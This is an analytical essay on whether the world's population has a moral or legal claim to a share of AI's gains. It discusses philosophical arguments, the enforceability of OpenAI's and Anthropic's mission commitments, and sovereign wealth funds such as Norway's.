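Gabriel and Kasirzadeh argue from human rights that people have a claim to a technology if they need it to get the basics of a decent life, such as food, health care and schooling, or if it is the best realistic way to provide them. A person's own government has the first duty to help. If it fails, the duty passes to others who are able to help, which could include an AI company. Article 27 of the Universal Declaration of Human Rights (1948) gives everyone a right "to share in scientific advancement and its benefits", though it also protects the material interests of authors. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh admit that AI is not yet necessary for most human rights, and that the claim ends once a person's basic needs are met, so a healthy, well-educated Norwegian would have no claim on these grounds.

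The argument from beneficence, the duty to do good, has no such limit. Its main premise is that if you can do something extraordinarily good with little sacrifice, you ought to do it. Developers of advanced AI are often in that position, so they ought to spread its benefits widely. The obvious objection is that AI is very expensive to build. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh answer that the cost is small compared with the possible gain to the world, but they concede that some philosophers think the absolute cost matters too.

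Training an AI model may cost billions of dollars, but letting one more nurse in Malawi use it might cost a few dollars a year. If she receives cash instead, someone else must give up the full amount. The premise about little cost therefore supports cheap access more easily than it supports a large dividend.

Gabriel and Kasirzadeh's third argument is about luck. A child born in sub-Saharan Africa is 15 times more likely to die before age five than a child born in a rich country, and neither child did anything to deserve this. If it is unfair for some people to be worse off through no fault of their own, and if fortunate people have a duty to reduce such unfairness, then they should use AI to reduce it. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh acknowledge that many people accept the unfairness but not the duty. They may think, for example, that we owe compensation only to people we have wronged. The argument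 also allows inventors to keep some of what they gain through effort and skill, since that part isn't luck.

The argument from shared knowledge is more specific to how companies make AI. Developers rely on centuries of mathematics and science, and on public data, schools and power grids. Because they profit from this joint effort, fairness requires them to give something back to the people who sustain it. The libertarian philosopher Robert Nozick denied that people must pay for public goods that merely happen to benefit them. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh reply that AI companies actively collect public knowledge on an industrial scale and build products from it.

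It is harder to show that everyone has contributed. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh raise the cases of fishers, young children and people on remote islands, and concede that the argument may not cover all of them without a further premise, such as common ownership of the earth's resources. Their practical answer is that nobody can trace each person's contribution, so the best approach is to make sure everyone benefits. This is only partly convincing, because a company could roughly count how much of its training text is in English and how much is in Chichewa, a language of Malawi. By that measure, Malawians would receive very little.

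The fifth and last argument concerns the world economy. Trade, finance and property rules bind people almost everywhere, affect their lives profoundly and are almost impossible to escape. Many philosophers think that such powerful rules must meet standards of justice. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh argue that the present rules fail even modest standards, pointing to the 650 million people who go hungry and to trade rules that favor rich countries. They conclude that those who benefit from this system, or have the power to correct its effects, should use technology to correct them. They accept that wealthy states may bear the first responsibility, and that philosophers disagree about how much equality global justice requires.

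Gabriel and Kasirzadeh conclude that everyone has a claim to something significant, that other considerations could outweigh this claim in a particular case, and that inventors may deserve more than other people. Such a claim is weaker than a right to an equal share, but Gabriel and Kasirzadeh firmly reject a moral right to keep all the benefits.

### Compensation for risk

People who live beside a chemical plant bear part of the danger of an explosion, so it seems unfair for the plant's owners to keep all the profit. *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI* (Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn, 2016) considers what policy should aim for if AI becomes far more capable than people, and includes universal benefit among those aims. *(notes on) Policy Desiderata for Superintelligent AI*, a reader's summary, explains the reasoning: if you force someone to take a risk, you should compensate them with a share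 of any reward. The heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all signed a 2023 statement that treats human extinction from AI as a serious risk. If they are right, their work exposes everyone to danger, so everyone should get a share of the gains.

The argument from shared risk covers people who contributed no training data, for whom the argument from shared knowledge is weakest. An islander whose writing was never used to train a model would still die in a global catastrophe. Rich people face the danger too, so people would still have this claim if poverty ended.

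The size of the payment is harder to settle. Suppose AI gives each person a 1 in 10,000 chance of dying. American regulators value each death prevented by a safety measure at roughly $13 million, which would make the risk worth about $1,300 per American. Estimates for poorer countries are usually much lower, because people there can afford to spend less on safety. If compensation followed these estimates, a Kenyan would get much less than an American for the same risk. Anyone who finds that offensive has a reason to favor equal payments.

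Compensation has other limits. It can't help people who have died, and it doesn't replace consent, since almost nobody outside the companies and a few governments can refuse the risk. AI might also make people safer on balance, for instance by helping to cure diseases, which would leave less to compensate them for. A commenter on *Open global investment as a governance model for AGI*, a proposal for selling shares in AI developers to the public, doesn't think it would be fair to give the developers a huge windfall if they have made a catastrophe more likely.

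### Is AI like oil?

Nobody made the oil under Saudi Arabia. In the 1970s the American philosopher Charles Beitz argued that a country has no special moral right to all the wealth from resources that happen to lie beneath it. He imagined people agreeing on rules for the world without knowing which country they would live in. He thought they would want to share resource wealth so that, wherever they ended up, their society could meet its members' basic needs.

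In *A Global Resources Dividend*, Pogge (1999) proposed that governments keep control of their natural resources but pay a small part of the value of whatever they use or sell into a scheme for the world's poorest people. He compared the poor's stake to preferred stock, a type of share that pays its holder but gives no say in decisions. He thought the scheme might initially need 1% of world output, which was then about $300 billion a year, or $250 for each person in the poorest fifth of humanity. A charge of $2 a barrel on crude oil would have raised about $50 billion of this and added about a nickel to the price of a gallon of petroleum products.

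Pogge regards these payments as something the rich owe the poor, not as charity. The English philosopher John Locke held that people could take things from nature if they left "enough, and as good" for others. They could take more only under rules that made everyone better off. Pogge argues that today's rules fail this test, because affluent people use most of the planet's resources while the poorest are largely excluded and get nothing in return. He also argues that rich countries uphold economic institutions that keep people poor, and that today's inequality grew out of conquest and slavery. If he is right, the rich are harming the poor, and their duty to stop is stricter than a duty to help strangers.

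Pogge's critics mostly agree that global poverty is unjust, but many doubt that rich countries cause it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *International Distributive Justice* (2013), the philosopher Mathias Risse points out that most people throughout history have been extremely poor, so contact with rich countries may have made the poor better off. Pogge answers that the right comparison is with a feasible set of global rules that would leave far fewer people in poverty. *Thomas Pogge's global resources dividend* (2005) reports a more practical objection, that the dividend's effects would be hard to predict and could even work against relieving poverty.

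This argument does not fit AI well. When one country burns a barrel of oil, no other country can use it, but when a company trains a model on an encyclopedia, everyone else can still read it, so the company has left "enough, and as good" for others. A writer whose customers switch to the model does lose income from her work, but she does not lose access to a natural resource.

Companies use natural resources to run AI, including copper, water and fuel for electricity, but most of AI's value comes from what people do with these materials. Suppose a company has $100 billion in annual revenue and spends $10 billion a year on natural resources. A 2% dividend on its resource spending would raise $200 million, while 2% of its revenue would raise $2 billion.

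The risks that engineers and investors took strengthen their claim to the gains. They put in years of work or billions of dollars without knowing whether they would succeed, and many AI ventures have failed. If the rest of the world shared the profits of the successful companies but not the losses of the failed ones, fewer people might invest. A very large return on one company doesn't prove that its investors got too much, because they may need it to cover losses elsewhere.

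The claims of workers and investors to a fair return can justify unequal shares, but they don't show that everyone else should get nothing. Property rights also impose duties on other people, who must not copy or use what someone else owns. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh ask how one party could create such a duty for the whole world just by inventing something, especially when many others helped make the invention possible.

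### The case for citizens first

In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), which shaped most of the later debate, John Rawls allowed economic inequality within a country only if it benefited the worst-off group. In *The Law of Peoples* (1999), he refused to extend this principle to relations between countries. He thought that a country's wealth depends mainly on its political culture and institutions, and that countries with decent institutions should live with the results of their own choices.

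Rawls imagined two equally rich countries. One industrializes and saves more, while the other prefers a more leisurely life, and decades later the first is twice as rich as the second. He saw no reason to tax the first country for the benefit of the second. Someone could defend a country's keeping its AI wealth in the same way. If the people of one country pay for universities and power plants and put up with data centers, while a similar country spends its money on longer holidays, the second has a weak claim to the first one's profits.

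Rawls argued that rich countries must help societies that are too poor or badly governed to maintain decent institutions. But he thought this duty ended once those societies could maintain such institutions on their own, however much richer other countries became.

The American philosopher Thomas Nagel distinguished even more sharply between citizens and foreigners in his 2005 article "The Problem of Global Justice". A state forces its citizens to obey its laws and makes those laws in their name. An unemployed clerk in Ohio must obey the property rules that make OpenAI's owners rich, and as a voter she shares responsibility for them. She can therefore demand a justification for the inequality the rules produce. A clerk in Nairobi is not a member of that political system, so Nagel would say that she cannot demand the same of the American government. He accepts that everyone has a duty to prevent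 starvation and similar suffering, but he calls it a duty of humanity rather than of justice.

In *Justice for Earthlings*, the British philosopher David Miller argues that national boundaries make global justice different from justice within a society. In his view, fellow nationals have special obligations to one another because they belong to a community that matters to them and make decisions together. They also share responsibility for the results, good and bad. If other nations had a claim to equalize those results, a nation would have less reason to plan for its future. Miller still thinks everyone in the world has a right to a basic minimum.

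Taxpayers, host communities and displaced workers have more concrete claims. American taxpayers funded much of the early research on computing and the internet, so they can reasonably expect something back. People near a data center put up with its noise and demand for electricity. A worker who loses her job to AI may have paid taxes for decades to support others who were out of work, and can fairly expect the same help.

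These claims justify paying some people more than others, but they do not closely follow national borders. Canadian public money supported Geoffrey Hinton's research on neural networks, the technology behind today's AI, when the field was unfashionable. People in Virginia who live beside a data center have a claim that people in Vermont do not share. If losing work to AI is enough to create a claim, a translator in Manila who loses work to AI has one too. An American worker's claim is stronger only if it rests on membership in a shared system of taxes and benefits, which the translator has never paid into.

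### Replies to the case for national priority

Critics of Rawls point out that the people who suffer from a country's choices are often not the ones who made them. A child in a dictatorship did not choose its economic policy, and neither did her parents. People in poor countries did not choose the effects of colonial rule either. Rawls's comparison of two countries is most persuasive when both are democratic and start with similar opportunities, which is rarely true when one has a frontier AI company and the other is in deep poverty.

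One objection to Nagel's argument is that states and international institutions coerce foreigners too. Joshua Cohen and Charles Sabel argued in 2006 that countries have no real choice about following the World Trade Organization's rules, because the alternative is to lose access to world markets. Arash Abizadeh points out that states also use force against foreigners at their borders. American threats of tariffs against countries that tax digital companies look like another case, because they limit how Kenya or India can share in AI's profits. Defenders of Nagel can reply that a tariff threat is much narrower than a legal system that governs every contract and wage. But if even limited coercion calls for justification, Americans may still owe something to the foreigners it affects.

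Pomona College's *Freedom, Markets, and Well-being* (2018), a set of course notes, asks whether Nagel's view would give people in a dictatorship a weaker claim to equality than people in a democracy, since they have less responsibility for the laws. It seems perverse for people to have a weaker claim to fair treatment because their ruler won't let them vote.

Simon Caney, another British philosopher, denies that shared institutions are necessary. He imagines two societies that know of each other but have no contact, one rich and one very poor. Two people with the same abilities and needs live very different lives because one was born in the rich society, and Caney sees nothing that entitles her to more. The American philosopher Michael Blake tests this view by imagining that a lost island, Atlantis, rises into a perfectly just world. Each islander owns a few diamonds and is much richer than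 the average person elsewhere. If equality between all people is a basic duty, the islanders must give up some of their diamonds even though nobody is in need and they have harmed no one, which many people would find hard to accept. Caney's case seems stronger partly because the people in the poor society are desperate, and one can want to help them without wanting everyone to be equally rich.

### Equal shares, a global minimum or ordinary aid

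These arguments lead to three main positions on how to divide AI's gains.

| Position | How it would treat a national AI fund | Strongest support |
|---|---|---|
| Equal shares for all | Everyone in the world gets the same payment | Compensation for risk; common ownership of natural resources |
| A global minimum, with national priority above it | The fund pays a fair part of the cost of bringing everyone up to a minimum, and citizens get the rest | Human rights; Miller; Pogge's dividend |
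| National priority with ordinary aid | Citizens get the whole fund, and the government gives aid from its general budget | Nagel; much of Rawls; the claims of taxpayers |

Equal payments have less support than one might expect. Beneficence favors giving most of the money to the poorest, since an extra dollar helps them more. The argument from luck also favors larger payments to people who start with less. *Natural Resources* makes this point about resource taxes, arguing that the proceeds should be distributed very unevenly if the aim is to reduce overall inequality. The argument from shared knowledge supports giving something to everybody, including people in rich countries, but it doesn't determine how much.

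The case for a global minimum needs fewer controversial premises. Someone can accept it because of human rights, unfair trade rules, or the view that preventing hunger matters more than making comfortable people richer. AI's owners would not have to pay the whole cost, since other wealthy people and countries have the same duty. Nearly ending extreme poverty might take roughly $500 billion a year. If the United States paid a quarter of that, which is close to its share of world output, and took it all from Sanders's fund, $125 billion of the $350 billion payout would go abroad and $225 billion would remain for Americans.

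Under national priority with ordinary aid, foreigners have no particular claim on AI's profits. The United States might still owe them help, but it would owe the same help if its wealth came from farming. This position is easier to defend when governments meet their duties of aid. When governments don't, even supporters of the position have a reason to send some of the AI money abroad.

As long as hundreds of millions of people live in extreme poverty, Miller and even Nagel could support large transfers, though for different reasons. The disagreement between the positions would be much greater if AI ended extreme poverty and also made Americans ten times richer than everyone else. Those who want only a global minimum could then say that Americans had done enough, while supporters of equal shares would think most of the work remained.

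### Can a promise create a new duty?

Several AI companies have said they will benefit humanity, so they may owe the world something even if all the arguments for universal benefit fail. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that people don't have to make promises but must keep the ones they make. If you promise to drive a neighbor to the airport, you owe her a ride you did not owe her before. In the same way, OpenAI could owe people in Malawi something that a rival that made no such promise does not.

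Whether OpenAI has made a promise of this kind depends partly on the words it used. A mission to "ensure" that AI benefits everyone could be a statement of purpose, and a company can fail at its purpose without breaking a promise. The 2018 Charter is closer to a promise because it states a fiduciary duty to humanity. But if the Charter is binding, it requires OpenAI only to act for humanity's benefit, so someone who gains only a little from a free chatbot would struggle to show that OpenAI had broken it.

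It is also unclear whether a company can make a promise to people who have never heard of it. Liberman (2020) sorts the main theories of promising into three groups, which differ on this question.

On one view, promising is a useful social practice, and people who benefit from it must follow its rules. OpenAI's stated mission probably helped it attract donations and staff, so it would be unfair for it to benefit from that trust and then ignore the commitment. This gives OpenAI a reason to keep its word even if the farmer in Malawi has never heard of the Charter.

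The American philosopher T.M. Scanlon argues instead that a broken promise wrongs the people whose expectations it raised. On this view, an early donor or an employee who turned down a better salary because of the mission could complain, but the farmer could not, because he expected nothing.

On the remaining view, people can bind themselves simply by promising. The farmer might then have a claim, although many philosophers would say he must at least know about the promise or have a chance to accept it. The philosopher Seana Shiffrin rejects a related condition, that the recipient of a promise must believe it will be kept. If she is right, OpenAI can't escape its commitment by pointing out that most people never took it seriously.

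The person who receives a promise can normally release the one who made it. If you promised your neighbor a ride, she can tell you that she no longer needs it. Humanity has no way to do this, so if OpenAI did make a binding promise in 2018, it cannot cancel that promise just by publishing new principles.

However, OpenAI can promise only what is its own to give. If Congress created a fund for Americans alone, Congress would not be breaking OpenAI's promise, because it never made that promise. OpenAI would still have to keep its commitment to everyone else with whatever money, technology and influence it had left.

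## Who can enforce a promise made to all of humanity?

Even if breaking a promise is wrong, there may be nobody who can sue over it. A judge will hear a case only from someone with standing, which is the right to bring that claim. If a builder takes your money and never builds your porch, you have standing but your neighbor doesn't. But if a company promises to benefit humanity and then doesn't, no one person has lost more than anyone else. Someone has to be given the right to act for everyone, and who that is depends on the legal form of the organization that made the promise.

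### Charities

OpenAI began in 2015 as a Delaware nonprofit. Its founding document gives it the purpose of ensuring that AGI benefits all of humanity, and rules out "the private gain of any person". Not For Private Gain (2025), an open letter from legal experts, nonprofits and former OpenAI employees, stresses that this is a charitable purpose, which the nonprofit's directors have a legal duty to pursue.

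American states leave the enforcement of charities' obligations mainly to the attorney general, the state's chief legal officer. If everyone who might benefit from a charity could sue it, a charity for the poor could face a lawsuit from every poor person it turned down. OpenAI answers to two attorneys general, Kathy Jennings in Delaware, where it is incorporated, and Rob Bonta in California, where it holds its assets. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) explains that Jennings represents the nonprofit's beneficiaries, "i.e., 'all of humanity'". The voters of Delaware, a state of about a million people, elect the attorney general.

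A teacher in Dhaka can write to Jennings or Bonta, but neither has to act on her letter. A few other people can go to court. A director can sue colleagues who breach their duties, and a donor can sometimes enforce the conditions of a gift. California's attorney general can authorize a private person to sue in the state's name. Some courts also hear suits from small, well-defined groups with a special interest, such as the residents of a charitable nursing home that is about to close. These exceptions don't depend on nationality, so a Nigerian who gave OpenAI money on written conditions might have standing. The farmer in Malawi has no standing because his only connection to OpenAI is that he belongs to humanity.

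Even with standing, the teacher would probably lose. Suppose she complained that the OpenAI Foundation's community grants had gone only to Americans. The foundation could answer that Americans are part of humanity and that a charity may choose among its possible beneficiaries, just as a cancer charity doesn't have to treat every patient. A purpose this broad lets the directors spend money almost anywhere, though they would be in much more trouble if they spent it on themselves.

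### Public benefit corporations

OpenAI's business and Anthropic are public benefit corporations, whose directors must balance profit against the public benefit in the charter. But under the Delaware Code, a director does not owe a duty "to any person" because of that person's interest in the public benefit. Only stockholders who own at least 2% of the shares, alone or together, can sue over the balance. If the company is listed on a national stock exchange, the threshold is 2% or $2 million worth of shares, whichever is less.

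The lower threshold for listed companies reduces the stock needed to qualify at Anthropic from $30 billion, at its $1.5 trillion valuation, to $2 million. *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026) gives a closing price of $88.91 on November 20, so $2 million would buy about 22,500 shares. A group of 225 people with 100 shares each could qualify, and some of them could live in Lagos. But each would need almost $9,000 of stock, and they would have standing as owners, not as members of humanity.

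A court would then judge such a group's claim by a test that is lenient toward directors. Suppose Anthropic's directors rejected a plan to sell Claude to Nigerian hospitals at cost because they wanted to spend the money on chips. The directors would win if they had informed themselves, had no personal interest in the decision, and had not chosen something that "no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve". They would probably also win if they approved the plan and an investor sued them for wasting money.

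The legal form therefore protects directors who are generous more than it protects the public from directors who aren't. Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at Berkeley, gave Ortutay the example of Elon Musk's 2022 offer for Twitter, which was so high that the directors had to accept it, even if they thought he was the wrong person to run the site. The directors of a public benefit corporation could have considered more than the price.

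### Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

Anthropic also thought this legal form was insufficient. It wrote that the form does not make directors "directly accountable to other stakeholders", and it created the Long-Term Benefit Trust to help fill the gap. The trust's five trustees have no financial stake in Anthropic. They choose their successors after consulting the company and hold a special share that lets them elect some of its directors.

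In an ordinary family trust, a trustee might look after money for two grandchildren, who can sue if he steals it. Anthropic's trust is a purpose trust, which serves a goal instead of particular people, so it has no beneficiaries who can sue as the grandchildren could. Delaware has a separate statute for noncharitable trusts of this kind, and the attorney general does not usually enforce them.

The trust's own terms therefore have to say who can enforce it. Morley, Berger and Simmerman, outside lawyers who helped Anthropic draft the terms, wrote in *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023) that the company could enforce the trust, and so could groups of stockholders who had owned enough of the company for long enough. The terms may have changed since then, and outsiders had trouble checking. As loops noted in *Anthropic's corporate structure* (2026), the trust agreement was still not public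 on October 7, 2026, shortly before Anthropic filed to go public.

The trustees' main power is to choose directors. Anthropic's filing states that the directors elected through the special share will form a majority of the board. According to Ortutay, however, the trust chooses only three of the seven directors by itself. The other stockholders elect three, with the founders holding 50.1% of the vote. The trust nominates the seventh, but a board committee that the founders will probably control must approve the nominee.

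Stockholders may also be able to override the trustees. Under the 2023 terms, a large enough majority of stockholders could change the arrangement without the trustees' consent. Mowshowitz concludes in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026) that the founders and employees together can still overrule the trust. The trustees could press Anthropic to do more for people in Malawi if they thought its purpose required this, but nobody in Malawi could force them to.

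### OpenAI's profit cap

OpenAI once had a rule that would have sent a large part of any windfall to its nonprofit without anyone having to sue. In 2019 it created a for-profit subsidiary under the nonprofit's control and capped investors' returns. The cap for the first investors was 100 times their money, so someone who put in $10 million could receive up to $1 billion. If that stake came to be worth $5 billion, the other $4 billion would go to the nonprofit.

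The nonprofit had to use the money for humanity, but the cap did not determine which people would get it. Altman cited the cap in testimony to Congress in 2023 as one of the safeguards that kept OpenAI focused on its mission.

In December 2024 OpenAI proposed to end the nonprofit's control and turn the business into a public benefit corporation. *Not For Private Gain* asked the two attorneys general to stop the plan, and so did a separate group of nonprofits, labor leaders and foundations. OpenAI's *Response to Petition for Attorney General Action* (2025) accused the second group of "serious misconceptions". By then OpenAI had agreed to leave the nonprofit in control, but it still intended to remove the cap.

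The restructuring took effect on October 28, 2025. In place of the excess profits, the nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, received a 26% stake worth about $130 billion at the time. It also received a warrant, which entitles it to more shares if OpenAI's share price rises at least tenfold within 15 years, according to Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025).

Whether the foundation gained from this exchange depends on how valuable OpenAI becomes. Let *V* be the value of the company and *C* the most that investors and employees could have taken under the caps. Ignoring the nonprofit's small direct stake and any new shares, it would have:

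*Under the cap*: *V* − *C*, or nothing if *V* is below *C*

*After the restructuring*: 0.26 × *V*, plus the warrant

OpenAI hasn't disclosed the details of the caps, so the table assumes that *C* was $1 trillion.

| Value of OpenAI | Nonprofit's part under the cap | Foundation's 26% |
|---|---|---|
| $500 billion | $0 | $130 billion |
| $1.2 trillion | $200 billion | $312 billion |
| $1.35 trillion | $350 billion | $351 billion |
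| $5 trillion | $4 trillion | $1.3 trillion, plus the warrant |

On this assumption, the old cap would have given the foundation more than the new arrangement does only if OpenAI is worth more than about $1.35 trillion. At $5 trillion, the warrant would have to raise the foundation's stake from 26% to 80% to make up the difference. A different cap would change the $1.35 trillion threshold, but the foundation would still lose the most if OpenAI made the enormous profits the cap was designed for.

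OpenAI has a reasonable answer. Investors had reportedly made their funding conditional on removing the cap, so a capped OpenAI might never have become worth $5 trillion. The company also says the stake and warrant together will probably make the foundation the largest long-term beneficiary of the company's success. Not For Private Gain raises a concern about the warrant, which gives the foundation a financial reason to favor speed when caution might be better for the public.

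### What the attorneys general obtained

Jennings and Bonta could have gone to court over the restructuring. They agreed not to object in return for conditions that Bonta's office set out in its *Memorandum of Understanding* (California Attorney General, 2025).

Most of the conditions concern control and safety. The foundation appoints the company's directors, who may consider only the mission, not profit, when deciding safety and security questions. A foundation committee can stop the release of an AI model. The company must publish a report on its progress toward the mission at least once a year. The foundation must give Bonta 21 days' notice before it agrees to changes such as a new mission or owner for the company. If the two sides disagree about the terms, they go to a court in San Francisco.

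OpenAI must also publish its 2018 Charter, which helps explain why the Charter was still on its website after the company's newer principles dropped the fiduciary duty to humanity. *Not For Private Gain* welcomed this condition but noted that the Charter is not part of the company's certificate of incorporation, where it would be legally binding.

Specific conditions are easier to enforce than a mission. Bonta could easily prove that OpenAI had missed an annual report, but he would struggle to prove that it had failed to benefit humanity. But the conditions barely mention who should receive money. They set no minimum for the foundation's spending and reserve nothing for poor countries. The rule about ignoring profit covers only safety and security, so the company's directors can weigh the mission against the stockholders' interests when deciding what to charge in Bangladesh.

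The foundation's control may also be weaker than it looks, because almost the same people sit on its board and the company's. Not For Private Gain points out that if these directors are loyal mainly to the company, the foundation's right to choose the company's directors gives it little control. Other stockholders can also remove company directors by a two-thirds vote, though no more than a third of the board in any twelve months.

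### Musk v. OpenAI

Elon Musk had a connection to OpenAI that most of humanity lacks, because he co-founded it and donated $38 million. He sued in 2024, claiming that his donations had created a charitable trust and that Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, had breached it by shifting OpenAI toward profit. He sought Altman's removal from the board and, according to the legal writer Finet, $150 billion.

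The case continued after the agreement with the attorneys general. In Bloomberg Law's *Musk Lawyer Vows Legal Fight to Unwind OpenAI Restructuring* (2025), Musk's lawyer argued that state officials could not "sanitize" what OpenAI had already done. The trial began in Oakland in April 2026 and included three weeks of testimony.

On May 18, after less than two hours of deliberation, all nine jurors found that Musk had sued too late, because the law gave him three years from the alleged breach. The verdict was advisory (Law360, *OpenAI Beats Musk Suit Over For-Profit Restructuring*), but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers accepted it and dismissed the claims (Fortune, 2026). The jurors stopped at the first question on the verdict form, so they never considered whether OpenAI had abandoned its mission (Daily Journal, *Jurors never reached Musk's allegations that OpenAI abandoned nonprofit mission*,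 2026).

The Washington Examiner's *Musk vows to appeal after losing case against OpenAI* quotes Musk promising to appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states. The judge suggested that the appeal would be difficult. Appeals courts rarely overturn findings of fact, such as a finding about when someone knew enough to sue.

A victory for Musk would not necessarily have helped anyone in Lagos. If the court had ordered the defendants to pay $150 billion to the nonprofit, its directors would still have decided where to spend the money.

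### The pull toward local beneficiaries

State officials who enforce a global promise have more reason to think about their own voters than about foreigners. Bonta entered into his agreement with OpenAI "on behalf of the People of the State of California". The agreement opens with OpenAI's contribution to jobs and tax revenue in California, and OpenAI agreed to keep its headquarters in the state. One clause describes the nonprofit's charitable assets in California as assets that "benefit the People of California". The agreement also protects the mission to benefit all of humanity, but it singles out only Californians.

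OpenAI also sought advice mainly from Americans. In early 2025 it set up a commission to recommend how its nonprofit should work. The Commission to Advise OpenAI's Nonprofit (2025) consulted more than 500 people and 100 organizations, which it said represented over 7 million Americans. That is about 2% of the country and less than 0.1% of the world. The commissioners acknowledged that AI is a global force, but they started with the communities "where our roots run deepest".

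The commission spent three months hearing directly from people its members knew. This was sensible, but people tend to recommend help for the problems they have just heard about. *Toward a People-First Future in the Age of Intelligence*, the commission's report, proposed emergency grants to community organizations, among other things. Two months later, OpenAI's nonprofit launched the People-First AI Fund, whose grants have all gone to American nonprofits.

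One of the commissioners, Robert Ross, used to run the California Endowment, a foundation created through an earlier conversion from nonprofit to for-profit. In the 1990s, many nonprofit health insurers became for-profit companies. Because they had built up their assets as charities or with tax advantages, regulators often required them to set aside the value of those assets for the public. When Blue Cross of California converted in 1996, about $3 billion went to two new foundations, including the California Endowment. Both work to improve Californians' health.

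Similar foundations elsewhere follow the old insurers' boundaries closely. The Missouri Foundation for Health serves 84 counties and the city of St. Louis, where its insurer did business, but not the Kansas City area. When Empire Blue Cross converted in New York in 2002, the legislature assigned 95% of the proceeds to the state, largely to fund raises for health care workers, and 5% to a foundation. The state's highest court upheld the arrangement in 2005.

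These cases show that a state can easily keep charitable wealth at home, but they are a poor argument for doing so with OpenAI's. When a charity changes form, the usual legal principle is that its assets should keep serving a purpose close to the original one. Blue Cross of California had insured Californians, so a foundation for Californians was a close match. OpenAI's nonprofit was meant to benefit all of humanity, so the same principle would favor a foundation that works worldwide. To their credit, Bonta and Jennings left the global mission in place and did not demand a fixed share of the foundation's money for their states.

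### Can a purpose work without lawsuits?

Defenders of these legal forms would say that a broad purpose is meant to guide directors, so counting who can sue is the wrong way to judge it. Most directors follow their duties without a court order. They ask lawyers what the purpose requires, record their reasons and explain themselves to employees who may have joined because of the mission. Anthropic pledged 5% of its shares to the public good without a lawsuit forcing it to. If every disappointed person could sue, directors might choose safe, conventional grants over an unusual program that could help many more people.

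OpenAI's change of plan in 2025 gives this reply some support. Most people who objected to its original proposal had no right to sue, but they wrote to officials who did, and OpenAI agreed to leave the nonprofit in control before any court had ruled. Someone in Lagos could have signed one of those letters. Still, OpenAI was negotiating with two attorneys general who could have taken it to court, so this is better evidence that the threat of a lawsuit works than that a stated purpose works without one.

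Publicity can help too. Gadinis told Ortutay that Anthropic's new obligations as a listed company, and investors' questions, could be as powerful as the special mechanisms in its structure. But investors are more likely to ask about revenue than about whether people in countries like Malawi benefit. Sarah Kreps of Cornell, who also spoke to Ortutay, worries that people in Silicon Valley are so sure they are doing good that they might not ask the right questions about what public benefit means.

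Guidance probably works better for safety than for sharing the gains. Before OpenAI releases a model, a committee assigned to review its safety can block the release. The agreements with Delaware and California give no one a similar job of checking whether people in Dhaka are getting a share of the gains.

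## Whom do sovereign wealth funds pay?

Sanders defends his proposed fund by pointing out that more than 100 sovereign wealth funds already exist, "from Norway to Alaska". In *Should Trump set up an AI sovereign wealth fund?*, Zuckerman traces the idea to Texas, which began paying for schools with money from selling public land in the mid-19th century, long before Norway or Alaska had a fund. Most later funds have also spent their money at home, even when they earned it abroad.

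### How Norway's fund works

Norway treats the oil and gas under its seabed as public property. The state earns money from them through taxes, its own stakes in oil fields, and dividends from Equinor, an oil company it mostly owns. An ordinary Norwegian company pays 22% tax on its profit. An oil company also pays a special tax of 71.8% on what remains, which brings its total tax to about 78% of profit. Norskpetroleum's *The petroleum tax system* justifies the special tax by the extraordinary returns from producing oil and gas. In May 2026 the government expected to receive 686 billion kroner from the industry that year, roughly $70 billion.

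This money goes into the Government Pension Fund Global, which invests only outside Norway. Spending it all at home would push up prices and the currency, which would hurt Norway's other exporters. The fund owns shares in more than 8,500 companies. Shares made up 72% of its investments in June 2026 and bonds 26%, with the rest in property and infrastructure. NRK's *Negativ avkastning for oljefondet i tredje kvartal* (2026) puts its value at 22,014 billion kroner at the end of September, which is about $2.3 trillion, or $410,000 for each Norwegian.

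Each year the Norwegian government moves some of the fund's money into the national budget, where it pays for hospitals, schools and pensions in the same way as tax revenue. Norwegians don't receive checks from the fund. A guideline from 2001 limits these withdrawals, over time, to the fund's expected return after inflation. The government first assumed a return of 4% a year and lowered this to 3% in its 2018 budget. If the fund earns 3% and the government spends 3%, the fund keeps its value and can support later generations too. From 1998 to 2025, it earned an average of 4.3% a year after inflation and costs.

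Norway's finance ministry aims to withdraw about 2.7% of the fund in normal years so that it can spend more in a recession. Teknisk Ukeblad's *Vil bruke 608,4 mrd. oljekroner neste år* (2026) reports that the government proposed to use 608.4 billion kroner in 2027. A budget deal on November 25 added 7.4 billion kroner, bringing the total to about $64 billion, or $11,500 per Norwegian. According to the Norwegian government's *3.1 Fiscal policy in 2026*, money from the fund now covers more than a quarter of the state's spending.

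The fund invests around the world for national beneficiaries. A factory worker in Spain may help earn the profits of a company that the fund partly owns, but the fund's share of those profits pays for hospitals in Bergen. Norway also gives about 1% of its national income in foreign aid, one of the highest rates in the world, but parliament approves the amount in each year's budget, and foreigners have no claim on the fund itself.

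### Ukraine's claim on the extra gas income

After Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022 and cut its gas deliveries to Europe, prices soared and Norway became the continent's largest supplier. In May the Polish prime minister, Mateusz Morawiecki, said Norway should share its "gigantic" excess profit. He accepted that Norway wasn't to blame for the war but called the profit "indirect preying" on it, according to Notes from Poland.

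Norway's finance ministry later estimated the excess by comparing gas export revenue in 2022 and 2023 with what Norway would have earned if prices had stayed near their average for the five years before the invasion. The difference was nearly 1.3 trillion kroner, or $111 billion. Halland and Mork (2024), in *Norway is a Ukraine War profiteer*, argue that the whole amount should go to Ukraine as military and financial support, and that the true figure is probably higher because the estimate leaves out oil.

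The 1.3 trillion figure may also be too high. Gas prices had already climbed steeply in 2021, so the comparison counts some of the increase from before the invasion. It also counts export revenue, some of which went to private companies, although the state takes most of the profit. newsinenglish.no's *‘War profits’ on gas fuel new debate* reports a much lower estimate by two master's students at a Norwegian business school, who attributed 334 billion kroner, or 27% of gas exports in 2022, to the war. Their estimate covers only one year and excludes exports to Britain.

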